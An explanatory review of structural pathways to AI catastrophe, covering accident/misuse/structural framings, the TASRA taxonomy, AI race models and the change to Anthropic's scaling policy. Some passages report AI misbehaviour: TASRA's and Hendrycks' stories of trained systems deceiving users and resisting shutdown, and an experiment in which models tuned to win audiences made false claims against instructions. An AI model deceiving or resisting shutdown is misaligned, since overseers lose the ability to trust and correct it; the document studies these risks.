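# AI catastrophe without goal-directed AI: structural pathways and their share of estimated risk

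## What counts as goal-directed AI, and what counts as a structural pathway

Research on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) asks how AI could kill humanity or permanently wreck its prospects, how likely that is, and what might prevent it. In the best-known accounts, the catastrophe results from a machine's plan. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) illustrates this conventional view with Nick Bostrom's paperclip story. A superintelligent system has the single goal of making paperclips, and it kills people because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain usable matter. It bears them no ill will, but kills them as a step in its plan to make more paperclips.

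Other accounts of AI catastrophe involve no such plan. Burning fossil fuels warms the climate even though no driver intends it and every engine runs as designed. Several researchers think AI could cause a catastrophe in a similar way, through competition between developers, interactions among many automated systems, or firms and states gradually ceasing to need people. A *structural pathway* is a route to catastrophe whose main cause is the incentives and interactions of many actors, rather than one system's failure or one person's malice.

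How quickly a catastrophe unfolds is a separate question from whether its cause is structural. Kasirzadeh divides AI catastrophes into decisive ones, which happen abruptly, and accumulative ones, in which smaller disruptions weaken institutions until another shock makes them collapse. These smaller disruptions include deliberate propaganda and cyberattacks, so a slow catastrophe can involve a lot of malice. A structural cause can also lead to a sudden catastrophe, such as a war that lasts only a few hours.

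### Goals, search, and systems with neither

*Goal-directed AI* means a system that chooses its actions because of the outcomes it expects them to have. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns roughly this idea into a test of whether a system would change its policy (how it acts) if its actions influenced the world differently. *Runtime search* is narrower. It means comparing possible actions by their predicted outcomes while the system is in use, rather than only applying the results of optimisation done in training.

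*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses chess to illustrate both runtime search and implicit planning. A program with runtime search goes through its possible moves, the opponent's replies and its own answers to those, then plays the move whose branch looks best. A neural network trained to win can instead propose a move instantly, without comparing alternatives. Bengio and colleagues credit such a network with a form of implicit planning, which makes it a modest example of goal-directed AI. An image classifier has neither property. It labels a picture "cat" or "submarine" and does not predict what will happen next.

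Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, draw the line by how a system works internally. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but is not an optimiser, because only its designer did any searching. Behaviour alone is a poor test, because one can describe anything as pursuing whatever it happens to do. Hubinger and colleagues also concede that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives, so the instant chess player remains hard to classify.

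*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) sorts the existing methods for detecting goal-directedness into behavioural and mechanistic ones and finds problems with both. Mechanistic methods look for goal-directedness in a model's internal activations, but they also have trouble identifying where it begins. A broad answer is easier to give for the AI agents that companies now sell, because an agent that writes out several approaches to a task and picks one based on its likely result is doing runtime search in words.

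### Catastrophe, extinction and takeover

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential. An *existential catastrophe* is the event itself, either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Extinction is only one of Bostrom's four classes. In the others, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, reaches it in a hopelessly flawed form, or reaches it and later ruins its prospects. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives examples in which people survive, such as a nuclear war that leaves a small population at subsistence and advanced civilisation never returns, or a totalitarian regime that uses technology to control the whole world permanently.

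*AI takeover* is an outcome in which AI systems that do not share human values govern the world. It need not involve extinction, since such systems might keep people alive. An existential catastrophe can also happen without takeover, for example through a permanent dictatorship with human rulers. Greaves describes a case in which AI replaces humanity entirely and then creates large numbers of beings with very good lives. From an impartial point of view that gives the human species no special weight, this need not be an existential catastrophe.

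The usual explanation of AI takeover relies on goals. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes systems whose goals are not aligned with human interests and which may therefore prefer a world they fully control. People could also give up control bit by bit to systems with no such preference. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption can cause humans to lose control even if no AI gains it. The probabilities of takeover, existential catastrophe and extinction are therefore different quantities, and published estimates often concern only one.

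### What "accident" and "misuse" leave out

The usual formulation of the structural view comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a Lawfare essay by Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019). Analysts at the time mostly sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents. In misuse, a person uses the technology unethically, for instance to make deepfakes. In an accident, the system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories focus attention on the last step in a causal chain, the culprit or the faulty system, and so on remedies at that step, such as punishing individuals or writing guidelines for engineers.

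Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railway network of 1914. On one prominent reading of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced states to mobilise either quickly and fully or not at all, which helped turn largely defensive decisions into a general war. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. As Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge, historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, so the example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how strong it is.

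A risk is structural if changing one agent's behaviour would barely reduce it, whereas a less malicious user or a more careful engineer would remove most of the risk in a plain case of misuse or accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set the snow off. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe later co-wrote, makes the test more exact. It defines structural risks as harms from the interplay of several people, organisations or AI systems that no one could have prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment (its fit with its developer's intentions) or one system's safety controls.

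### How AI changes the situation people act in

Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe how AI and its environment influence each other. Their main example of AI changing the environment is nuclear deterrence, which depends on a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Submarines provide this ability because they are hard to find, and an attacker that locates nine out of ten still risks retaliation from the tenth. As long as each side believes the other could retaliate, neither gains by striking first.

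Suppose AI makes it much easier to collect and sift sensor data. A state could then track submarines, missiles and command posts that used to be hidden, and perhaps destroy them, making the other side's retaliatory force less secure. Even a mistaken fear of this would have much the same effect. In a crisis, a government that expects to lose its weapons if it waits has a reason to escalate early, and its rival, knowing this, has a reason to move even earlier. Both face this pressure even if each wants only to defend itself.

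The resulting war need not involve AI at all. Human leaders could order human crews to fire decades-old missiles, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that AI would still have raised the risk. The AI could be a classifier that picks submarines out of noise, with no goals and no search. It would not have malfunctioned, and a state that wants it for its own defence is hardly misusing it. The argument is still theoretical. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible the scenario is, and its plausibility depends heavily on whether states can answer better detection with better concealment.

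They see similar mechanisms in cyber operations and in markets. AI might favour attackers over defenders, which would put states under pressure to break into each other's networks first. If AI raises the returns to scale, it might also favour large companies and so produce monopolies.

### How the situation changes the AI that people build

An accident that looks technical can also have structural causes. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, and commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' vehicles. They also felt they had to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cuts to the unit. Better engineering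 might have helped, but so would different incentives.

Regulators and courts can change the incentives for every firm in a country at once, but states have no such authority above them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote the former US deputy defence secretary Robert Work, who thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained a speed advantage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same pressure on today's developers, who risk losing market share to less cautious competitors if they delay a release for more testing, and says governments face a similar trade-off if they believe other countries are taking fewer precautions.

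### Why the category overlaps with the other two

The Uber crash was both an accident and a product of incentives. Clarke and Whittlestone, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, treat this overlap as normal. They see structure primarily as a perspective that one can take on any risk, including misuse. For example, researchers who publish a language model for the sake of their reputation may make it available to people who then mass-produce misinformation. Some cases are neither accidents nor misuse. Competent and well-meaning actors might hand more and more control to advanced systems because they could not otherwise stay competitive, economically or militarily.

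Clarke and Whittlestone point out that if every risk has a structural side, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. They would rather ask how much structural causes contribute to a given risk, or how far a change in incentives would reduce it. They do allow structural risks to be defined as those in which structural causes are especially important, provided one says so and accepts vague boundaries. A definition by "main cause" is of this kind. It makes it possible to speak of a *structural share*, the part of an estimate of total AI risk that falls on structural pathways, but the share will be vague because "main" is vague.

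In a later comment under the post, its lead author doubted that the categories were worth using, since malice, incompetence and incentives usually occur together. Krueger, who thinks most of the risk is structural, rejects the older pair of labels in *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*. In the discussion of that piece, Rohin Shah remarked that people can be blamed for an "accident", as with Boeing's 737 MAX crashes, whereas "structural" suggests to him that no particular person or organisation was at fault.

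### Many stakeholders, and nobody in charge of the total

Shah's remark fits best when there are many participants. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) describe the use of AI as delegation and observe that most safety research had focused on one person delegating to one system. They don't expect that arrangement to last. Once somebody has a powerful system that follows instructions, outsiders will want a share in controlling it, and its makers may disagree about what to do with it. The makers also have a commercial incentive to sell copies, and rival groups have a strong incentive to reproduce its capabilities, so many people will soon be delegating to many systems.

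"Multi-stakeholder" adds many developers, deployers and affected people, each responsible for part of the outcome, with no one responsible for the whole. Critch and Krueger imagine one group running a system that manages machine-learning development and another group publishing an open-source algorithm. The first group's system incorporates the algorithm and gains the one ability it lacked to become unstoppable, so neither group built the dangerous system alone. Critch and Stuart Russell later based a taxonomy, TASRA, on this kind of responsibility.

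Critch and Krueger also describe a hopeful view, which is that people have coordinated before without special technical tools. For example, states agreed to ban the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. Evidence from deployed AI agents is thin. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), which examines 177,000 software tools made for agents, describes their structural risks as mostly theoretical and not yet materialised.

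### Two senses of "requires no goal-directed AI"

A pathway meets the *strict sense* if it would still lead to harm even if none of its AI systems used search at runtime. The deterrence example meets it because a classifier is enough. So would any pathway resembling Critch and Krueger's comparison with a virus, which can kill a far more intelligent host by replicating faster than the immune system can respond. The strict sense excludes runtime search but not every trace of a goal, so a pathway may still include systems like the instant chess player. The test is largely hypothetical, since developers are building agents that do plan, but it shows how much of the harm depends on planning.

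In the *weak sense*, AI systems may do any amount of planning to carry out the tasks their owners set, but none pursues a goal its owners did not intend. For example, two rival firms might each run an agent that plans how to cut costs, and together the agents might erode a safety margin that neither firm wanted to lose. The weak sense includes many more pathways than the strict one, so a structural share that uses it will be larger.

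A hidden goal is hard to verify because a system may behave well in order to serve it. For this reason, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes behavioural success as an increasingly weak signal of alignment. It also finds that the evidence for deliberate scheming by AI is limited and often anecdotal. An outside observer could easily mistake a hidden-goal case for a structural one, or the reverse.

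In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) calls a process "agent-agnostic" if it tends to the same result whichever people, firms or AI systems carry out its steps. This differs from both senses above. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. Anyone can lead, and stragglers will catch up, but every member is an agent with a destination in mind. An agent-agnostic process can therefore include many systems that plan, and Critch's catastrophe stories begin with the invention of an algorithm that combines language processing with planning.

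## How risk taxonomies place harms for which no one is responsible

Lists of AI risks that start from a culprit or a faulty system can easily miss harms that have neither. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) tries to close that gap with fault tree analysis, a method from safety engineering. An engineer starts from the event she wants to prevent and asks a question about it, such as whether a certain valve was working. Each answer becomes a branch, and a further question can divide each branch again. If the answers to each question cover all the possibilities, the final branches together cover every way the event could happen.

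Critch and Russell start with AI harm on the scale of a whole society and classify it by accountability. They ask whose actions led to the harm, whether those people formed a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately.

### Five questions and six types

The tree first separates harms by whether a unified group, such as a company, a military or a social movement, is primarily accountable for creating the technology. If there is no such group, the harm is classified as "diffusion of responsibility". If there is one, the classification depends on whether its members expected a major impact on society, whether they expected a substantial risk, whether they intended to harm anyone and, if so, whether they were acting for a state.

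Critch and Russell do not sort risks by whether the AI is goal-directed, so the last column below classifies their examples using the definitions of goal-directed AI and runtime search.

| Type | Answer that leads to it | Example | Does the example need goal-directed AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Diffusion of responsibility | No unified group is accountable | Employers and police rely on the same arrest-prediction tool | No |
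| 2. Bigger than expected | The creators expected no major impact | Machine-written hate speech, made to test a filter, leaks onto the internet | No |
| 3. Worse than expected | They expected a major impact but no substantial risk | An email assistant makes its users distrust one another | No, training on feedback is enough |
| 4. Wilful indifference | They expected a risk but did not intend harm | A company's automated testing favours settings that cause users problems | No, trial and error is enough |
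| 5. Criminal weaponisation | Creators outside government intended harm | Criminals refit a delivery drone to carry explosives | No, the criminals supply the goal |
| 6. State weaponisation | Creators acting for a state intended harm | Armed drones kill people in large numbers | No, the state supplies the goal |

The email assistant comes closest to needing a goal. It gets positive feedback whenever a user sends a message it suggested, and nervous users send more of these messages. It therefore drifts towards warning users that a friend might be jealous or offended, and over several years a large part of the population becomes anxious about writing to each other. The assistant need not foresee this result. But Critch and Russell warn that systems trained this way might also learn to deceive their users or to stop them from switching the system off, and preventing shutdown is easier to explain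 in a system that anticipates outcomes. The automated testing system does search while in use, but it does so by trying settings on real users and keeping what works, so it need not predict anything.

All five questions are about the creators, not the AI. If a superintelligent system escaped from a well-meaning company, the event would count as "worse than expected", along with the email assistant, or as "wilful indifference" if the company had known of the risk and gone ahead. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that TASRA has no variable for whether humans take part in causing a catastrophe, or how many do. Separating the risks that involve goal-directed AI from those that don't would require dividing each type.

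### Diffusion of responsibility

Critch and Russell describe the first type in TASRA, diffusion of responsibility, as partly a hedge in case the other five types leave something out. They fault an earlier taxonomy by Roman Yampolskiy for presuming that an AI system's creators have a single intention. There may be no such intention when several systems built for different purposes are involved, and TASRA's other five types also refer to what the creators intended.

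"TASRA: a Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI" gives the 2010 "flash crash" as a real-world example, in which trading algorithms from many companies together caused US share prices to plunge. It also includes a fictional story, "Self-Fulfilling Pessimism", in which scientists develop and freely release an algorithm that answers questions about a person from information that is public or for sale, such as social media posts, CVs and browsing history. Employers use it to ask whether an applicant is likely to be arrested in the next year. Courts and regulators try to ban the practice on privacy grounds but struggle, because anyone may use the underlying information.

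Innocent people who resemble past offenders now have trouble finding work, and some of them steal to meet basic needs. The police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate. Because unemployment predicts property crime, the algorithm directs the police towards people without jobs, and the police arrest more of them. News of some arrests reaches social media, where it becomes new data for the algorithm, and those arrested find it even harder to get hired.

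This example uses invented numbers to illustrate such a loop. Suppose 10,000 people resemble past offenders on paper, and 1,000 of them are out of work. Only the police use the tool at first. Each year they arrest 2% of those with jobs and 12% of those without, partly because some people without wages steal and partly because the police watch them more closely. When employers adopt the tool, another 1,000 people in the group end up without work. After that, each additional arrest in the data leads employers to turn away five more people who resemble the person arrested.

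| Invented figures | Out of work | Arrests among those with jobs | Arrests among those without | All arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before employers use the tool | 1,000 | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Round 1 | 2,000 | 160 | 240 | 400 |
| Round 2 | 2,500 | 150 | 300 | 450 |
| Round 3 | 2,750 | 145 | 330 | 475 |

The group's arrest rate rises from 3% to 4.75% in three rounds, although its members were no more inclined to crime at the start than before. Anyone who checked the tool's pessimistic predictions about this group against arrest records would find them justified, because the tool helped cause the arrests.

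Each round in the table adds half as many jobless people as the one before, because ten people losing work lead to one extra arrest, and one extra arrest leads employers to turn away five people. With this multiplier of 0.5, the loop levels off at 3,000 people out of work and 500 arrests a year. If each arrest instead led employers to turn away twelve people, the multiplier would be 1.2, and the number out of work would go from 2,000 to 3,200 to 4,640, rising by more each round until no one in the group had a job. A feedback loop can therefore exist and still level off. Critch and Russell give no figures that would show which case their story fits, though they cite research by Raphael and Winter-Ebmer on one link in the loop, the effect of unemployment on crime.

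The tool only outputs predictions. It has no goal and compares no actions, so the story meets the strict sense of a pathway without goal-directed AI. Whether no one is responsible is less clear. The question in the tree is about who created the technology, and in the story one team of scientists did. Taken literally, the story therefore moves on to the next question, and it belongs under "bigger than expected" if the scientists expected no major impact. Critch and Russell's description of diffusion of responsibility also covers the technology's use, which is presumably why they put the story there. They mention it again under "bigger than expected", as a case of a technology whose reach grows when people copy it many times. The scientists could arguably have prevented the harm by keeping the algorithm to themselves, but the data were on sale and another team could have built the same thing.

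The harm in the story also falls on part of society, and the employers and police keep all their power. Critch and Russell claim that all of humanity could lose power in a similar way, but they base this claim on a different story, the "Production Web", in which automated companies come to trade mainly with one another.

### The same story in three other schemes

*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database compiled from existing work, lists TASRA with more than a dozen other classifications. Three schemes that include structural risks show how much the placement of those risks depends on what the classifier sorts by.

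*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) sorts risks by where the chain of causes begins. It adapts two categories from *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*: AI risks with structural causes, and other risks that AI helps to cause. Kilian's versions are "antecedent structural causes" and "antecedent AI system causes". One structural cause is developers' custom of publishing their models openly, which can give hostile states a powerful system as soon as anyone else has it. A social media recommendation algorithm is an AI system cause because it may gradually change what users want to see and make their views more extreme.

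Kilian adds a third class for harmful feedback loops because they can turn a manageable problem into a lasting one. In Kilian's account of the chip trade, distrust of China's merging of civilian and military research contributed to US restrictions on advanced chips. The restrictions then encouraged a black market and sped up China's own chip production, both of which work against a government trying to stay ahead.

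The prediction tool fits all three classes because the scientists released it openly, it changed how employers hire, and its outputs fed back into it as inputs. "Feedback loop" fits best because the loop causes most of the harm, but Kilian admits that this kind of sorting is something of a "chicken-and-egg problem".

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) divides risks into four sources, which are malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. It matches these to intentional, structural, accidental and internal causes, and cites Yampolskiy's taxonomy for the idea. Hendrycks's textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (2024), keeps the same four sources.

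The prediction tool doesn't fit well into any category in Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme. Nobody in the story means harm, no laboratory has an accident, and people haven't lost control of the tool. That leaves the AI race, the only category with a structural cause. But the scheme defines a race by competitive pressure to deploy unsafe systems or give up control to them, and nothing in the story suggests that an employer who refused the tool would lose out to rivals.

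The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. The first two are close to the older pair of misuse and accidents, and systemic risks are those that arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy. The prediction tool fits that definition because it does little damage until many employers and police forces use it. But the chapter on systemic risks covers only effects on the labour market and on human autonomy, and its labour-market section is about AI doing people's work, not AI deciding whom to hire. The 2026 edition also leaves out bias, which the 2025 edition covered, and restricts itself to general-purpose AI. A specialised screening tool might therefore fall outside the report altogether, while a chatbot asked to make the same prediction would not.

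| Scheme | What it sorts by | Where the prediction tool lands |
|---|---|---|
| Critch and Russell | Who created the AI and what they intended | Diffusion of responsibility, or "bigger than expected" on a literal reading |
| Kilian | Where the chain of causes begins | Harmful feedback loop, with a claim to both other classes |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | The source of the risk | AI race, although nobody is racing |
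| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | How the harm arises | Systemic risk, if the tool is general-purpose |

Kasirzadeh's division into decisive and accumulative catastrophes would sort the story once more, this time by speed.

### Coverage without likelihood

Critch and Russell themselves point out that an exhaustive taxonomy can be worthless. Sorting AI disasters by whether each happens on a prime-numbered day of the month, for example, would cover every case without helping anyone. They consider a taxonomy useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests ways to reduce them.

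Diffusion of responsibility meets that standard reasonably well. In the prediction-tool story, an inspector auditing any one employer would find lawful use of public information, and the harm would show up only in the combined figures. Critch and Russell compare this to lead in food. One meal contains too little for a diner to notice, but the effects build up over years, so regulators test food instead of relying on diners to detect the lead. For AI, they propose creating institutions that can monitor how computing and communications systems interact worldwide, and having companies report their use of computing power much as they already report their use of money. These proposals are sketches, and Critch and Russell say that judging what such institutions find will probably require a new discipline combining control theory, economics, law and other fields.

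None of the four schemes includes estimates of how likely its risks are. The obviously structural category is one of six in TASRA, one of four for Hendrycks and colleagues and one of three in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but these fractions only reflect how each scheme groups risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that including a risk does not imply that it is likely or severe. Kilian proposes an index of structural change, based on measures of how fast AI spreads, how far companies and armed forces adopt it, what policies governments pass and how dependent people become. Kilian says the index would not directly quantify any specific risk.

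Hendrycks and colleagues think a failure to stop AI races would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. They base this on how competition works, not on the number of categories in their taxonomy. Their judgement can't be converted directly into an estimate of the structural share of risk, because their race category includes AI systems with goals that nobody gave them. In one of the category's stories, companies keep copying the systems that perform best and unwittingly favour ones that deceive people and protect themselves. These systems end up pursuing their goals without regard for human wellbeing, so the story doesn't describe a pathway without goal-directed AI, even in the weak sense.

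## Competition that rewards lower safety

Hendrycks and colleagues worry about AI races, which can lower safety even when nobody wants less of it. Suppose two developers would both prefer that everyone test new systems for an extra six months. If only one does the extra testing, it loses customers to the other, whose less tested system reaches the public anyway. If its rival does the extra testing, it can win customers by skipping its own. In this prisoner's dilemma, each developer releases early whatever the other does, and both like the result less than if both had done the extra testing.

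*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to states. It measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's capability weighted by the intensity of the rivalry. A state that slows down for safety becomes less secure if its rival does not, so both cut safety to the minimum they can get by with. The argument assumes that safety work slows capability growth, so it doesn't apply to precautions that can be taken without slowing down.

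### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this idea into a small mathematical model that later papers have extended. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

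Building a successful AI is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins at e = 0, as long as the AI is safe, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster at e = 1. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, so capability mostly decides the race when µ is large. At µ = 1, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

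Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. They solve the model for n teams in three cases that differ in what the teams know.

| What each team knows | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ / (en) | 1 − µ / (en) |
| Its own capability, x | x / (en − e + 1) | 1 − µn / ((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) |
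| Everyone's capability | Δ / e for the leader, where Δ is its lead | 1 − µ / (e(n + 1)) |

Safety cannot exceed 1, so these risk formulas hold only while µ is fairly small, and longer formulas apply at larger µ. The first row comes from comparing what a team gains and loses by cutting its safety by a small amount, ε. The cut raises the team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to the team than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and the cut makes those wins riskier, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en).

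Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows anyone's capability. If both choose total safety, each wins half the time and there is never a disaster, so the race is worth 0.5 to each. If one team lowers its safety to about 0.82, it wins 66% of the time and 82% of those wins avoid disaster, which raises the race's worth to 0.54 for that team. The other team's best reply is about 0.70, the first team's reply to that is 0.62, and so on down to 0.5, where neither gains from a further cut. At that point the chance of disaster is 50% and the race is worth 0.25 to each team, half its worth under total safety.

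Every team would gain if the general level of safety rose, but no team can raise it alone. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, a firm's expected payoff is the average safety level multiplied by a number that depends on enmity and the number of firms.

The following figures for the chance of disaster come from putting other values into the formulas, with µ still at 1.

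| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and in the two-team case without information it removes the risk completely. Adding teams usually increases the risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. The risk falls because only weak teams take chances with safety in this case, and a weak team seldom wins a five-team race.

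Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, in their model, the risk is always lowest when developers don't know anyone's capability, including their own. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's precautions depend on how far ahead it is. If the leader has a capability of 0.8, the runner-up has 0.5, and enmity is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. At any higher level, the runner-up could overtake it by taking fewer precautions and still have some chance of success. If the lead were 0.6 instead of 0.3, the chance of disaster would be 40%. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research resembled the case of ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be. Developers now publish benchmark scores and can try out each other's products, which moves them towards the riskier cases.

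These percentages are not forecasts, because the model has a single prize and a single decision, and nobody has measured µ or e for real companies.

### What changes when rivals can react

Real developers can also watch one another and respond, which the teams in this model can't. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). Safety research advances at a fixed rate between those speeds, and the danger depends on how far the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research. Two selfish firms can now both pause in equilibrium when they are level and not too far ahead of safety research. Each knows that breaking the pause would change what the other does next.

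There is also an equilibrium in which both firms race. It persists even if safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can, so better safety research doesn't guarantee that they will wait for it. Even in the cautious equilibrium, firms start racing once they are a certain distance above the safe level. Cuts were inevitable in the earlier model, but the later one has two possible outcomes, and which one occurs depends largely on what each firm expects the other to do.

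The incentive to cut corners also depends on the chance of being caught. *To regulate or not* (2019) models teams that develop AI over many rounds and share the market in proportion to their speed. Unsafe teams are faster, but they risk being detected and earning nothing that round. Suppose the market is worth 10 a round, precautions cost 1, and an unsafe team is one and a half times as fast as a safe one. Against a safe rival, a team earns 4 by being safe and 6 by being unsafe and undetected. If the chance of detection exceeds one in three, an unsafe team earns less per round on average than a safe one, although a team could still cut corners to win the prize for finishing first.

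### Tuning language models to win

In these models, people decide how much safety to give up. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether competition can lower standards without anyone deciding to lower them. They trained two small open-weight language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over an audience with sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, or social media posts about news stories. For each task, they used 1,024 real products, candidates or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing.

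Another model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who read two competing messages, commented on them and chose one. In the simpler training method, the model being trained learned to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning it had written beforehand. In the second method, called text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the messages for harmful content.

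The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean that the audience liked the trained model's messages no better than the untrained model's.

| Setting and model | Trained model's win rate | Kind of harm | Share of messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | False product claims | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | False product claims | 2.3% → 2.6% |
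| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% → 5.5% |

In one case, the product description for a watch cover didn't mention its material, and the trained model advertised "soft and flexible silicone". In another, a post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements also increased, from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama. This happened even though El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful.

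The headline figures make the effect sound larger than it was. El and Zou report a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, but this was an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts, or from about 17 posts to 49. Llama's disinformation in the same setting fell by 29%. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods, and the method that produced the 6.3% gain raised deception by only 5.7%. The abstract's election figures combine results from the two models. Only the social media figures come from a single model and method.

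A simulated audience can show that training a model to please a particular judge sometimes pushes it towards false claims, even against instructions, but not that real customers or voters would reward those claims. El and Zou acknowledge that the simulated readers saw only the finished messages, whereas real people may know better and punish a lie. When they repeated the experiment with an audience described by traits such as age and income instead of biographies, training still increased popularity, false product claims and populism. On average, it didn't change election disinformation, and it slightly reduced encouragement of unsafe behaviour.

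El and Zou tested one result on people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), close to the simulated result. But the checker flagged fewer than 3% of those descriptions as misleading, so most of their extra appeal must have come from something other than deception. It is therefore still unclear how much a seller would lose by filtering out the false claims.

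### What developers have done under pressure

The clearest evidence that competition has changed a safety commitment comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a "collective action problem": if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

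Anthropic's new policy makes some commitments depend on competitors. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, or if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The July 2026 version still included an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, give reasons not to read too much into the change. Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards. Since 2024 the old policy had contained a footnote allowing weaker safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection, so the promise to pause was never unconditional. They think Anthropic probably would not have paused in any case. Competition was not the only stated reason for the change, since the old thresholds had given the company an incentive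 not to admit that a model had crossed one. Anthropic itself wrote that the situation it feared, pausing while others continued, had not yet arisen, so it was changing a promise about the future in response to competition it expected.

Evidence about other developers is thinner. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), a blog post, describes a clause that lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a rival ships first. NPR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) covers an outside review that found leading companies retreating from some safety protocols, though that doesn't show competition was the reason. Employees describe the pressure directly in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), where 1,171 people at frontier AI companies state that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI progress. They ask the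 US government to support international work on tools for slowing down together.

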